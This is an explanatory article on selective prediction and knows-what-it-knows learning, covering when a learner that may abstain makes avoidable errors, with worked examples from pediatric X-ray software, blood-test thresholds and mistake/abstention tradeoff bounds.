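# Knows-what-it-knows learning and selective prediction as standards for avoidable error

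## What makes an error avoidable when a learner can decline to answer?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system may decline to answer an input instead of giving its best guess. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classifiers with a reject option. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a much stricter version, in which a learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times but must not give a wrong answer. Declining in any of these forms is called abstaining and is usually written ⊥. Once a system can abstain, it might have withheld any wrong answer it gives, and anyone harmed by that answer can ask why the system gave it.

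Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program for reading chest X-rays, on images of 958 children aged 2 to 14. The developer had trained the program on 262,445 X-rays of adults. It scores each image from 0 to 100 on each of ten findings and marks a finding as present when the score passes 15. One child, a four-year-old at a German hospital, had a malformation of the veins and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The program located the abnormality correctly but wrongly labelled it as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air). None of its ten labels fitted. The right output would have been something like "abnormal, but of unknown kind", which the program had no way to report.

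A family doctor in the same position can refer the patient to a specialist. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) introduces the subject with that comparison. The doctor weighs the risk of a wrong and perhaps catastrophic diagnosis against the time and money a referral will almost certainly take. Some newer X-ray systems have a similar option. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates its confidence in each case and how well the image fits the training data, then either issues a decision or hands the case to a human with a suggested label.

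### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose a classifier receives 100 X-rays and would get 84 right and 16 wrong if it had to answer them all. It abstains on the 20 it is least confident about. Each X-ray then falls into one of four groups.

| | The classifier's answer is, or would have been, right | The classifier's answer is, or would have been, wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers | 72 right answers | 8 wrong answers | 80 |
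| It abstains | 12 needless abstentions | 8 justified abstentions | 20 |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, here 80 percent. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines both in general for a selective classifier, which is a pair (f, g) where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is the probability of answering input x. Coverage is the average Φ = E[g(X)], and selective risk is E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ, where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

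Selective risk is the figure that matters to a patient who has received an answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, because in the medical uses it covers, a doctor sees an accepted prediction with no warning.

A stricter threshold lowers this risk but also lowers coverage. Suppose the same classifier now answers only 50 X-rays, 48 of them correctly. Selective risk falls from 10 to 4 percent. The classifier gives six fewer wrong answers, but needless abstentions rise from 12 to 36, so it loses four right answers for each wrong one it avoids. A system that abstains on everything makes no errors, as El-Yaniv and Wiener observe, but it is useless. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a common safeguard, which is to set a minimum coverage and then find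 the lowest selective risk possible within that limit.

Neither rate directly measures needless abstentions. A better classifier could also answer 80 X-rays and get 8 wrong, while its withheld answers for the other 20 were all correct. Its coverage and selective risk would match those in the table, although every referral was unnecessary. To find this out, someone has to record the withheld answers and check them later.

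### Two models of learning without the option

The two classic models in learning theory require the learner to answer every time, and both allow some errors. Both start from a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules in which the learner looks for the true one. Suppose a blood test gives a whole number from 1 to 10, and a patient is ill exactly when the result is at or above an unknown cut-off, also a whole number from 1 to 10. The hypothesis class then has ten rules, one for each cut-off. A problem is realizable when the true rule belongs to the class, as it does here.

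Now suppose a patient with a reading of 3 turns out to be healthy and one with a reading of 7 turns out to be ill. Only the cut-offs 4, 5, 6 and 7 are still possible. These cut-offs form the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with everything observed so far. All four imply that a reading of 2 means healthy and a reading of 9 means ill. For a reading of 5, two imply healthy and two imply ill.

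*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the model now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives a batch of examples from a fixed but unknown distribution and produces a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule must be wrong on no more than a share ε of new inputs from the same distribution. Valiant's version used a single parameter for both ε and δ, and it allowed the rule to produce false negatives but no false positives. The modern definition uses separate parameters. As *Foundations for Machine Learning* (Stefanus, 2018) presents it, the guarantee must hold for every distribution on which the problem is realizable.

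Valiant illustrated the sampling argument with an urn containing marbles of S types. After 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the probability is above 1 − 1/h that the types not yet seen together make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that is 2,921 draws. Rare types may still be missing from the sample, and the calculation holds only for the urn that was sampled. Likewise, a PAC guarantee for a classifier trained on adults' X-rays does not extend to a child's X-ray, which is like a marble from a different urn.

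*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced the mistake-bound model, which assumes no distribution over inputs. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, even one that an adversary has chosen to mislead the learner. The learner answers each one and then finds out the correct answer. The measure of performance is the total number of wrong answers over the whole run, and the mistake bound is the largest possible total. In the blood-test example, a learner can follow the majority of the surviving cut-offs. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a learner that starts with ten makes at most three mistakes. The learner cannot predict when the last of the three will come.

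In both models, a learner that meets a reading of 5 has to guess, and a wrong guess counts against the allowance. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied learners that train on a batch of examples and may abstain. Their strategy answers only where every hypothesis in the version space agrees, which in the blood test means abstaining on readings of 4, 5 and 6. Because the problem is realizable, the version space contains the true rule, so a unanimous answer must be right. They also proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can have larger coverage.

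The proof depends on realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's candidate rules is correct. If illness sets in at different readings in men and in women, no single cut-off is correct for everyone, and the cut-offs not yet ruled out may all agree on a wrong answer. The X-ray of the four-year-old is a plainer example, because no rule that chooses among ten labels could have identified the malformation.

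### The weak and the strong sense of "could have abstained"

In the weak sense, a system could have abstained if ⊥ was one of its possible outputs. Since such a system can output ⊥ on any input, every error it makes is avoidable in this sense, and the term doesn't distinguish careless guesses from freak accidents.

An error is avoidable in the strong sense if the learner also had information showing that its answer was unsafe. In the blood test example, if the learner wrongly answers "ill" to a reading of 5 when the surviving cut-offs are evenly split, the error was avoidable in the strong sense. If the surviving cut-offs all give the same answer, but it is wrong because the true rule was never in the hypothesis class, the error was avoidable only in the weak sense.

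Outside such toy problems, information about safety comes in degrees, and the hospital may have it when the program does not. In the German case, the program's European clearance covers people aged 14 and over, so the hospital could have known from the child's date of birth alone that the image was outside the approved use. (The study was retrospective, and nobody treated the child based on those labels.) But age is an imprecise warning. Agarwal and colleagues found that the program was right about whether a child had any relevant finding in 799 of the 958 cases, so abstaining on every child would have prevented 159 wrong verdicts and discarded 799 right ones. Accuracy was 78 percent below the age of seven and 89.7 percent above it, so a rule with a lower age limit would have discarded fewer right answers. The article lists the vendor, Lunit, among its affiliations but states that the company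 had no part in the study's design or analysis.

The program's own scores were a poor warning. It gave a score of 73, far above the threshold of 15, to a bone tumour in a ten-year-old's rib, and classified it as consolidation, fibrosis and nodule. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, note that neural networks can produce very confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. Their team, led from the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore built a separate detector. It works as follows:

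- A neural network learns to tell healthy from abnormal chest X-rays in a large collection made up almost entirely of adults.
- The detector takes the network's internal features for each training image and computes their average.
- It measures how similar a new image's features are to that average, and raises a flag if the similarity lies more than three standard deviations from its usual value.

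The detector flagged 85.4 percent of children's X-rays without using any examples labelled as children's, but it also flagged about 15 percent of adult X-rays. In a stream of 1,000 images of which 50 show children, those rates would produce about 43 correct flags and 142 flags on adults. Abstaining on every flagged image would send many readable images to a radiologist.

The flag is also less specific than it looks. The same method flagged 85.2 percent of images from a Spanish hospital, though *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children make up only about 3 percent of that hospital's collection. The detector evidently responds to any difference from the training images, including differences between hospitals and machines, and Zamzmi and colleagues say that it cannot identify the cause. Such a flag is some evidence that an answer is unsafe, but it is much weaker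 than the proof that a split version space provides.

### Ignorance and chance

An answer can be unsafe because the learner has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty). If the possible cut-offs disagree about a reading of 5, seeing one more patient with that reading would resolve the disagreement. But if half of all patients with a reading of 5 are ill, for reasons the blood test does not pick up, the learner could see a million of them and still be wrong half the time.

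An error caused by randomness can still be avoidable in the strong sense. A learner that knows the odds are even also knows that its answer is unsafe, so it can abstain, although more data would not help it predict the outcome. If the learner is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, abstaining also means that someone who knows the answer can label the case, giving the learner a new example.

The border between chance and ignorance depends on what one chooses to measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of two classes that overlap when the learner sees a single feature. Adding a second feature may separate the classes and remove the randomness, but the learner then needs more data to fit a rule in the larger space, so part of the chance has turned into ignorance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*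 (2023) goes further and finds no precise definition of either term, since what is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. An error blamed on pure chance may therefore have been avoidable if another feature had been measured.

More data does not always remove ignorance either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever enough data would remove. It argues that some ignorance would remain after any amount of data from the setting in which the system works, even though a single example from elsewhere would remove it. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples reduce and a part that only data from a different source reduces. Something similar holds for the X-ray program, which would have learned little about malformations in small children from another quarter of a million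 adult images. Collecting more of the same data after each failure does not necessarily make the next error less likely.

### Negligence, strict liability and three standards

In law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care. To judge what was reasonable, some courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. A negligent error is therefore an avoidable error that reasonable care would have prevented. Under strict liability, by contrast, a person or firm is liable for a harm however much care they took.

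Blaming a system's makers for every error that was avoidable in the weak sense would amount to strict liability. The strong sense is closer to negligence, because it depends on whether there was a warning. But an error that was avoidable in the strong sense is not necessarily negligent, since a warning may be so unreliable that a careful hospital would be right to override it. The 799 correct verdicts on children are an argument for overriding a warning on those grounds.

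Learning theory has three standards for a system that can abstain. KWIK learning forbids wrong answers. Classification with a reject option assigns a loss to wrong answers and to abstentions, and lets the system answer when the expected loss from answering is lower. Conformal abstention uses a calibration set, labelled examples held back from training, to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of wrong answers below a set limit. The classifier in the table gives eight wrong answers, so it fails the first standard. Whether it meets the second depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a referral. It meets the third if the limit is 10 percent of the answers it gives, but not if the limit is 5 percent.

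## What must a learner do to know what it knows?

Twenty years before KWIK learning, Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, described a learner that may abstain but must never be wrong. As in Valiant's model, it trains on labelled examples from a fixed but unknown distribution. It then produces a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if every "Yes" or "No" the program gives is correct. A program that always answers "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also required the program to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on less than a share ε of inputs.

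ε and δ concern only how often the program abstains. An unlucky sample may leave the learner with a program that abstains far too often, but the program must never give a wrong answer, whatever the sample.

Their example is a simplified tax rule for who counts as a dependant. The taxpayer must provide more than half of the person's support, and the person must not file a joint return. The person must also either have an income below $1,900 and be the taxpayer's child or parent, or be the taxpayer's child and be under 19 or in college. Because such a rule is hard to learn all at once, a teacher breaks it into seven steps, such as "child or parent of the taxpayer", and teaches them one at a time.

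For each step, the learner lists every simple formula the step could be and crosses out any that the examples contradict. The finished program answers only if, at every step, all the remaining formulas agree about the person. The true formula is never crossed out, so when the remaining formulas all agree, they are right. The program rarely abstains because, after enough examples, each remaining formula probably differs from the true one for very few people. If there are l steps with at most K remaining formulas each, and each formula is wrong for at most a share ε/(lK) of people, the program abstains on at most a share ε of people.

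The program might abstain, for example, on an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and other intermediate ancestors have all died. It can also identify the step that caused the disagreement, so the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that step.

Later authors studied the same model under other names. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) lists "perfect selective classification", which is El-Yaniv and Wiener's version, and "confident learning". *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) notes that many simple classes are not learnable in this model. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) avoids part of this difficulty by letting the learner ask more informative questions than "what is the label of this example?".

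### The KWIK protocol

Rivest and Sloan's guarantee of usefulness holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A learner whose own decisions affect which inputs it meets next cannot rely on that. Li and colleagues designed KWIK learning for such cases, which are common in reinforcement learning, and so made no assumption about where inputs come from. A run proceeds as follows:

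1. The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ.
2. The environment chooses the true rule h* from H. It may choose whichever rule is worst for the learner.
3. The environment chooses an input x, again as unhelpfully as it likes.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
5. If the learner predicts, ŷ must be within ε of the correct output y = h*(x). A single prediction outside that range makes the entire run a failure.
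6. If the learner outputs ⊥, it observes y, or a noisy version of y.
7. The environment chooses the next input, and steps 4 to 6 repeat.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The total number of abstentions must stay within a limit B(ε, δ), called the KWIK bound. Ideally, this bound grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. When the only labels are yes and no, "within ε" means correct.

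In their 1988 model, Rivest and Sloan used the failure probability δ to allow for samples that make a program useless. Li and colleagues instead use it to allow for runs in which the learner is wrong, and their definition makes no such allowance for runs with too many abstentions.

The learner sees the correct output only after it abstains. As Balsubramani points out, abstaining (⊥) therefore works as a request for a label, and the learner gets no new information when it answers, unlike in the mistake-bound model. Any KWIK learner can be turned into a mistake-bound learner by making it guess whenever it would have abstained, and it then makes no more mistakes than its KWIK bound. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can require exponentially many abstentions, even when the class can be learned with few mistakes.

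### Working out a cost without guessing

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network to find the lowest-cost route. Each edge has a vector of three numbers. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a fixed weight vector w = [1, 2, 0], which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The agent can see the edge vectors but not the weights, and it observes an edge's cost when it crosses that edge.

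Suppose the agent has crossed an edge with vector [1, 1, 1] at a cost of 3 and an edge with vector [1, 0, 0] at a cost of 1. It can now work out the cost of an edge it has never crossed, with vector [0, 1, 1]. That vector equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so the cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are.

The learner cannot make such a calculation for an edge with vector [0, 0, 1]. The weights [1, 2 − t, t] fit both observations exactly for any number t, and they give this edge a cost of t. The two observations are therefore consistent with any cost for this edge, so a KWIK learner must abstain.

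An ordinary regression program would choose one set of weights and use it for every prediction. Li and colleagues suggest [1, 1, 1] as a natural choice, which is the case t = 1. These weights fit the data and give the right cost for [0, 1, 1], but they put the cost of [0, 0, 1] at 1 when it is 0. The quality of the fit does not show that the first prediction is safe and the second is a guess. In the paper's network, this overestimate makes the lowest-cost route appear to cost more than the one the agent already uses. The agent therefore never tries the better route and never makes the observation that would correct the error.

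The KWIK algorithm for this problem stores the vectors on which it abstained, together with their costs. When a new vector arrives, the algorithm solves a system of linear equations to check whether the vector is a linear combination of the stored ones. If it is, the algorithm predicts the same combination of their costs. If not, it abstains and stores the new vector. At most three vectors can be linearly independent in three dimensions, so the algorithm abstains at most three times. In this example, it abstains on [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 1], after which it can predict the cost of any edge.

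A learner can also be certain of an answer before it has identified the true rule. In another of the paper's examples, the learner must predict the distance from each input point to a hidden point in the plane. It abstains on the first input and sees the distance, which places the hidden point on a circle around that input. A second abstention gives another circle, and the two circles usually cross at two places, either of which could be the hidden point. Every point on the line through the first two inputs is equally far from both places, so the learner can answer correctly anywhere on that line without knowing which place is right. It needs a third abstention only when an input falls off the line.

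### The enumeration algorithm

When the hypothesis class is finite and the observations contain no noise, the enumeration algorithm works for every problem. It keeps track of the version space, which is the set of hypotheses consistent with the observations so far. If all of these hypotheses predict the same output for an input, the algorithm gives that output. Otherwise it abstains, observes the correct output and deletes the hypotheses that predicted something else.

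Li and colleagues apply it to a bar where one regular patron is an instigator and another is a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The learner sees who is in the bar and must predict whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons, A to J, there are ten possible instigators and nine possible peacemakers for each, so there are 90 hypotheses. A run might begin like this:

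| In the bar | Hypotheses predicting a fight | Hypotheses predicting no fight | Output | Observation | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0 | 90 | No fight | None | 90 |
| A, B, C | 21 | 69 | ⊥ | Fight | 21 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 21 | No fight | None | 21 |
| A, B, D | 12 | 9 | ⊥ | No fight | 9 |

The learner needs no data to predict a quiet first evening, because a full bar always includes the peacemaker. From the fight on the second evening, it can infer that A, B or C is the instigator and that none of them is the peacemaker. It can therefore predict a quiet evening when only D, E and F are in the bar, even though it has never seen that group on its own.

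Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis but never the true one, so the algorithm abstains at most 89 times. The actual maximum is lower in this example. Any group that splits the original 90 hypotheses has at least nine on each side, so the first abstention removes at least nine.

The simplest alternative is to memorize. The learner repeats the recorded outcome for any group it has seen before and abstains on any other. This requires only that the same group always produces the same outcome, but with ten patrons the learner may need to abstain 1,024 times, once for each possible group. The enumeration algorithm abstains less often because it also assumes that there is exactly one instigator and one peacemaker.

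Listing every hypothesis is impractical for large classes and impossible for infinite ones, but a learner can sometimes test whether hypotheses agree without listing them. El-Yaniv and Wiener show how to do this for linear classifiers, which separate two groups of points with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The learner adds the new point to its training data as a positive example and checks whether a line can still separate the two groups. It then repeats the check with the point as a negative example. If both checks succeed, classifiers that fit the training data disagree about the new point, so the learner must abstain. The usual practice is instead to abstain when a classifier's confidence score falls below a threshold, which El-Yaniv and Wiener note does not produce the optimal rule.

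### Why the learner must wait for unanimity

With yes/no labels and no noise, a learner that must never fail can answer only when all the hypotheses in the version space agree. The enumeration algorithm therefore could not predict "no fight" on the second evening in the bar, even though 69 of the 90 hypotheses did and following the majority might have seemed reasonable.

Suppose two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, are both consistent with every label the learner has seen, but on the next input h₁ predicts yes and h₂ predicts no. If the learner answers yes and h₁ is the true rule, the answer is right. But h₂ could equally have been the true rule, with the same inputs. The learner would then have seen the same labels and given the same answer, which would have been wrong. Answering no is unsafe for the same reason, because h₁ could be the true rule. The only output that is safe under both hypotheses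 is ⊥.

Allowing a small failure probability δ barely changes this. If the learner is deterministic and the observations are noise-free, that guess makes it fail with certainty when h₂ is the true hypothesis, so it still cannot make the guess for any δ below 1. A randomized learner could guess very occasionally and keep its overall chance of failure below δ, but it would still have to abstain on nearly every disputed input.

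El-Yaniv and Wiener use the same argument for learners that train on a batch of examples. In the blood test example, suppose a learner sees one healthy patient with a reading of 3 and one ill patient with a reading of 7, and would then call a reading of 5 "ill". Their proof constructs a distribution on which such a learner makes errors. Suppose 45 percent of patients have a reading of 3, 45 percent have 7, and 10 percent have 5, and the true cut-off is 6. About 40 percent of samples of two patients will contain one reading of 3 and one of 7. After any such sample, the learner will be wrong about the 10 percent of patients with a reading of 5. It might do well on other distributions, but it cannot guarantee zero errors on all of them.

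The same argument applies to guesses that turn out to be right. Suppose a learner had followed the majority on the second evening in the bar, and the evening had been quiet. The KWIK protocol would not have counted that run as a failure, because the answer was accurate. But the learner would still not qualify as a KWIK learner, because a KWIK guarantee must hold under every hypothesis in the class. The same rule fails if the instigator is A and the peacemaker is J, and the learner had no evidence against that possibility.

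The size of the majority makes no difference either. If 89 hypotheses predict no fight and one predicts a fight, the learner must still abstain, because KWIK learning assigns no probabilities to hypotheses and the environment may make the least plausible one true. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as a special case of a model with a finite penalty for abstaining and an infinite penalty for a wrong answer, provided the learner receives a label in every round. Under those penalties, even a tiny chance of being wrong outweighs the benefit of answering.

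Few people would be this cautious in ordinary life. If a bar owner called the police every time one hypothesis in 90 predicted a fight, the police would soon stop responding. But the rule gives a clear way to test whether an error was avoidable in the strong sense, by checking whether the version space was split.

### When the true rule is not in the class

A unanimous answer is certain to be right only if the problem is realizable. Suppose the bar has two instigators, A and B, and J is the peacemaker. On the first evening, A and C are there, and the learner abstains and observes a fight. That leaves 16 hypotheses, and in all of them the instigator is A or C. On the second evening, B and D are there. All 16 hypotheses predict no fight, so the learner does too, but B starts one.

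The learner does not find out about this mistake, because the protocol reveals the outcome only after an abstention. Li and colleagues' algorithm checks for an empty version space, which would show that the true rule was missing from the class. With yes/no labels, however, the version space never becomes empty. The learner abstains only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them matches whichever label it then observes. The learner may keep giving the same wrong answer about B indefinitely.

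Another of the paper's examples shows how certainty depends on the chosen hypothesis class. An unknown function gives 2 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 8, and the next input is 1. One learner assumes that the function measures the distance from a hidden point on a line. Only the point 4 fits the data, so this learner predicts 3. A second learner assumes that the function is a straight line, and only one line fits, so it predicts 5/3. Each learner is certain because only one hypothesis in its class fits the data, but at most one learner can be right.

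Li and colleagues combine the two learners into one that abstains when they disagree. It abstains on the input of 1, observes an output of 3 and discards the straight line. This works because one of the two classes contains the true function. If neither did, the two learners might agree on a wrong answer, and the combined learner would give it.

The KWIK definition requires the limit on abstentions to hold even when the true rule is not among the learner's hypotheses, but it cannot require accurate answers in that case. Li and colleagues left open how to extend KWIK to such problems. In *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) proposed a version in which the hypotheses need only be approximately right. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even in simple problems.

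### Noise and errors without fault

Noise weakens the guarantee even when the true rule is in the class. Rivest and Sloan report that their procedure can tolerate some noise in the labels, but that it then behaves "not quite as good" as it does without noise. Li and colleagues include noise in their definition of knows-what-it-knows learning and allow for it through the failure probability δ.

A simple case is a biased coin that comes up heads with an unknown probability p. The learner does not have to predict the next flip, which depends on chance, but it must either state p to within ε or abstain. Each time it abstains, it sees one flip.

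The algorithm abstains a fixed number of times, T, and from then on reports the share of heads it saw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, puts the probability that this share is off by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

T ≥ (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 50 × ln 40 ≈ 184.4, so the learner abstains 185 times. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738. Noise also makes it harder to learn edge costs in d dimensions. The learner abstains at most d times without noise, but the known bound with noise grows roughly as d³/ε⁴.

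Unanimity is no longer a workable standard. One observation in the bar can prove a hypothesis false, but a coin that lands heads 185 times in a row might still be fair, although a fair coin is extremely unlikely to do this. Every sequence of flips is possible for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so no number of flips can rule out any of these values, and a learner that insisted on δ = 0 would have to abstain forever.

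Suppose the coin is fair and the learner sees 72 heads in 185 flips. It reports a probability of 0.389, which is wrong by slightly more than 0.1, so the run fails. Because the learner no longer abstains, it sees no more flips and keeps repeating the wrong figure. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the learner fails at most 5 percent of the time for any coin. For a fair coin, the actual probability of failure is about half a percent.

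The learner in this run followed the algorithm exactly. Its error was avoidable in the weak sense, since it could have output ⊥ a 186th time, but not in the strong sense, since it had no warning. A coin that lands heads 39 percent of the time would be expected to give about 72 heads in 185 flips, and the learner could not distinguish that coin from a fair one that happened to land heads unusually rarely. A learner that guesses when its version space is split does have a warning, because it can detect that the remaining hypotheses disagree. Even the strictest of the learning standards therefore allows some errors that are not the learner's fault.

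But a person chooses δ. Lowering it from 5 percent to 1 percent would take only 80 more flips, for a total of 265, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 381 in all. If flips take little effort and a wrong estimate could hurt someone, a designer might find it hard to justify stopping at 185.

The designer also has to count how many estimates the learner will make. If it estimates the bias of 100 coins and allows a 5 percent chance of failure on each, the guarantee permits an average of five wrong estimates. To keep the chance of any failure below 5 percent, Li and colleagues divide δ by the number of coins. Each estimate then has an allowed failure probability of 0.0005 and requires 415 flips.

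## How many "I don't know" answers does a ban on mistakes require?

Suppose a clinic's form has 40 yes/no questions, and a patient may join a drug trial if the answers meet every requirement on a hidden list, such as being over 18 and not smoking. A program has to predict, one patient at a time, who is eligible. Learning theorists call this kind of eligibility rule a conjunction of n Boolean variables, and here n is 40.

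A program that must always answer can learn this rule with few mistakes. It starts with all 80 possible requirements on its list, a yes and a no for each question. It answers "eligible" only if a patient meets every requirement on the list, so at first it always answers "not eligible". Its only mistakes are rejecting eligible patients, and after each one it removes every requirement that patient failed. The first mistake removes 40 of the 80, because each patient gives only one answer per question. Each later mistake removes at least one more, so the program makes at most 41 mistakes. Li and colleagues give the general limit as n + 1 for n questions, and note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions for the same class of rules. For n = 40, that is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

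### One positive input among a million

Rules that almost never apply cause most of these abstentions. Suppose exactly one of the 2^20 possible combinations of a pharmacy's 20 drugs is dangerous, and a program must label each combination it receives as safe or dangerous. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, uses the general form of this problem, in which one of 2^n inputs is positive, to show how hard KWIK learning can be.

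A program that answers "safe" by default makes one mistake, on the dangerous combination, and classifies every combination correctly after that. A KWIK learner isn't allowed even one mistake. Until it has seen the dangerous combination, any new combination could be the dangerous one, so it has to abstain and wait for a pharmacist to check. Each "safe" result rules out only one hypothesis. If the dangerous combination comes last, the learner abstains 1,048,575 times.

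The clinic's form has the same problem. If the 40 questions are grouped into 20 pairs and every patient answers yes to exactly one question in each pair, there are 2^20 possible patterns of answers. For each pattern, there is a possible list of 20 "yes" requirements that no other pattern meets, so a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the patterns one by one. This count is too low, because a list with a requirement for all 40 questions admits only one of 2^40 patterns, and the same argument then gives about 1.1 trillion abstentions.

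The blood test with ten possible cut-offs shows the gap. Suppose the readings arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every patient is healthy. Each reading rules out one cut-off, so a KWIK learner abstains nine times, while a learner that follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs makes at most three mistakes. Readings from the middle of the scale would have ruled out several cut-offs at once, but a KWIK learner does not choose its inputs.

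### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues relaxed the ban by allowing the learner up to k mistakes. The aim is still to abstain as rarely as possible. Unlike a KWIK learner, this one receives the correct answer in every round, so it can learn from its mistakes. With one mistake allowed, the pharmacy program never needs to abstain.

Their method works for any finite class. With a million hypotheses and one permitted mistake, for example, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses predict yes and how many predict no for each input. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 members, the learner answers with the majority; otherwise it abstains.

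Each abstention removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than 1,000 members, and the learner can then use the enumeration algorithm, which abstains at most 998 more times. The total stays below 2,000, compared with 999,999 under a complete ban. For k mistakes, the number of abstentions is at most

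(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

The idea comes from a well-known puzzle. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. A person with a single egg would have to go up one floor at a time, because a break would end the search. With two eggs, the person can drop the first from floor 14, then 27, then 39, shortening the jump by one floor each time. When the first egg breaks, the person uses the second to test the floors in the last gap, one at a time. This takes at most 14 drops, or about √(2n) for a building with n floors.

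A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, because it narrows the search sharply but uses up an egg. An abstention is like an egg that survives, which rules out some floors and can be dropped again. A learner with k permitted mistakes is like a person with k + 1 eggs, because a learner with no mistakes left can still proceed one step at a time. Sayedi and colleagues used the puzzle's shrinking jumps to improve their bound for one mistake from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, the bound falls from 2,000 to about 1,414.

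### An exact count

These bounds depend only on the size of the class. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives a measure that also takes the class's structure into account. The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that always answers. The adversary plans a tree of inputs, reveals the opposite of each prediction, and ensures that some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels so far.

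In the extended version, the learner may also abstain, and the adversary decides in advance which label it would then reveal. The dimension is the total number of mistakes and abstentions the adversary can force on a learner allowed at most k mistakes. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal strategy, the learner responds to a disputed input by working out the worst-case total for each of its three possible outputs and choosing the output with the lowest. For k = 0 and yes/no labels, the dimension is the exact KWIK bound of any class for deterministic learners, which Li and colleagues had no general way to calculate.

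For a class of n cut-offs, the extended dimension is the largest t for which C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ n, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. With a million hypotheses, the two results give these figures:

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions for any class (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes plus abstentions for cut-offs, exact worst case (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
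|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |

Permitting the first mistake reduces the number of "I don't know" answers by far more than permitting any later one. A learner that always follows the majority makes at most 19 mistakes here and never answers "I don't know."

In the blood test, permitting one mistake reduces the worst case from nine abstentions to a total of three mistakes and abstentions, with at most one mistake among them. The learner answers with the majority if at most three of the ten cut-offs disagree, and otherwise abstains. The majority learner could make three mistakes.

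However, allowing mistakes does not always help. Suppose there are infinitely many possible inputs and up to l of them are exceptions to a general rule. A learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain an unlimited number of times, but one allowed l mistakes never needs to abstain. If the learner must find a cut-off that can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, an adversary can force unlimited abstentions even if the learner is allowed any finite number of mistakes.

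Counting hypotheses is also slow, because their number is often exponential in the number of variables. Sayedi and colleagues therefore give a fast algorithm for disjunctions, rules whose answer is yes when at least one relevant variable is on. When the answer isn't already settled, the learner says yes if the input switches on two or more variables whose relevance is unknown, and abstains if it switches on exactly one. Each wrong yes shows that at least two variables are irrelevant, and each abstention settles whether one variable is relevant, so with n variables and M mistakes, the learner abstains at most n − 2M times.

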